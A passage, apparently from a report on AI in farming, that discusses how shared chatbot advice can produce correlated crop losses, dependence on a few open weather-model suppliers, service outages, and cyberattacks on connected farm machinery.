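where *σ* is the typical effect of mistakes on one farm's harvest and *ρ*, from 0 to 1, measures how far farms make the same mistakes. If *σ* is 20 per cent and a million farms err independently, the national harvest is off by only 0.02 per cent. If *ρ* is just 0.1, it is off by 6.3 per cent. In a country that cannot import, a shortage of that size could raise the price of a staple by about 21 per cent, using the demand elasticity of 0.3 from the price example.

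Farmers faced the risk of shared mistakes before AI. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of American maize because most of the hybrids had the same genetic weakness. Public advisers have long sent the same bulletin to whole regions. Chatbots can tailor their answers, but many may rely on the same language model and the same few manuals. The World Bank gives the example of guidance that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley but harmful on the plains of Bihar. It recommends that developers test a chatbot before release by trying to provoke dangerous answers, such as a wrong pesticide dose. Sending a new forecast or recommendation to a few districts first would also limit the damage from a mistake.

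Dependence on a few suppliers is another risk. India could build its monsoon forecast cheaply because Google and ECMWF let anyone download their models. The World Bank finds that the share of important new AI models released openly has been falling since 2020. If the best weather models were no longer released openly, poor countries would have to pay for them or use older ones. A shared service can also fail when farmers most need it, as in May 2024, when a solar storm disrupted satellite guidance on many American tractors during planting.

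Connected machines also give attackers more targets. In 2021 criminals shut down the American beef plants of JBS, which process about a fifth of the country's beef, until the company restored its systems. JBS paid them $11 million. In 2022 thieves stole Deere harvesters from a dealer in occupied Ukraine, but a remote lock kept the machines from starting. An attacker who gained control of such a system could stop machines across a region during harvest. Smallholders who work by hand would keep working, though those who also buy food could still face higher prices.
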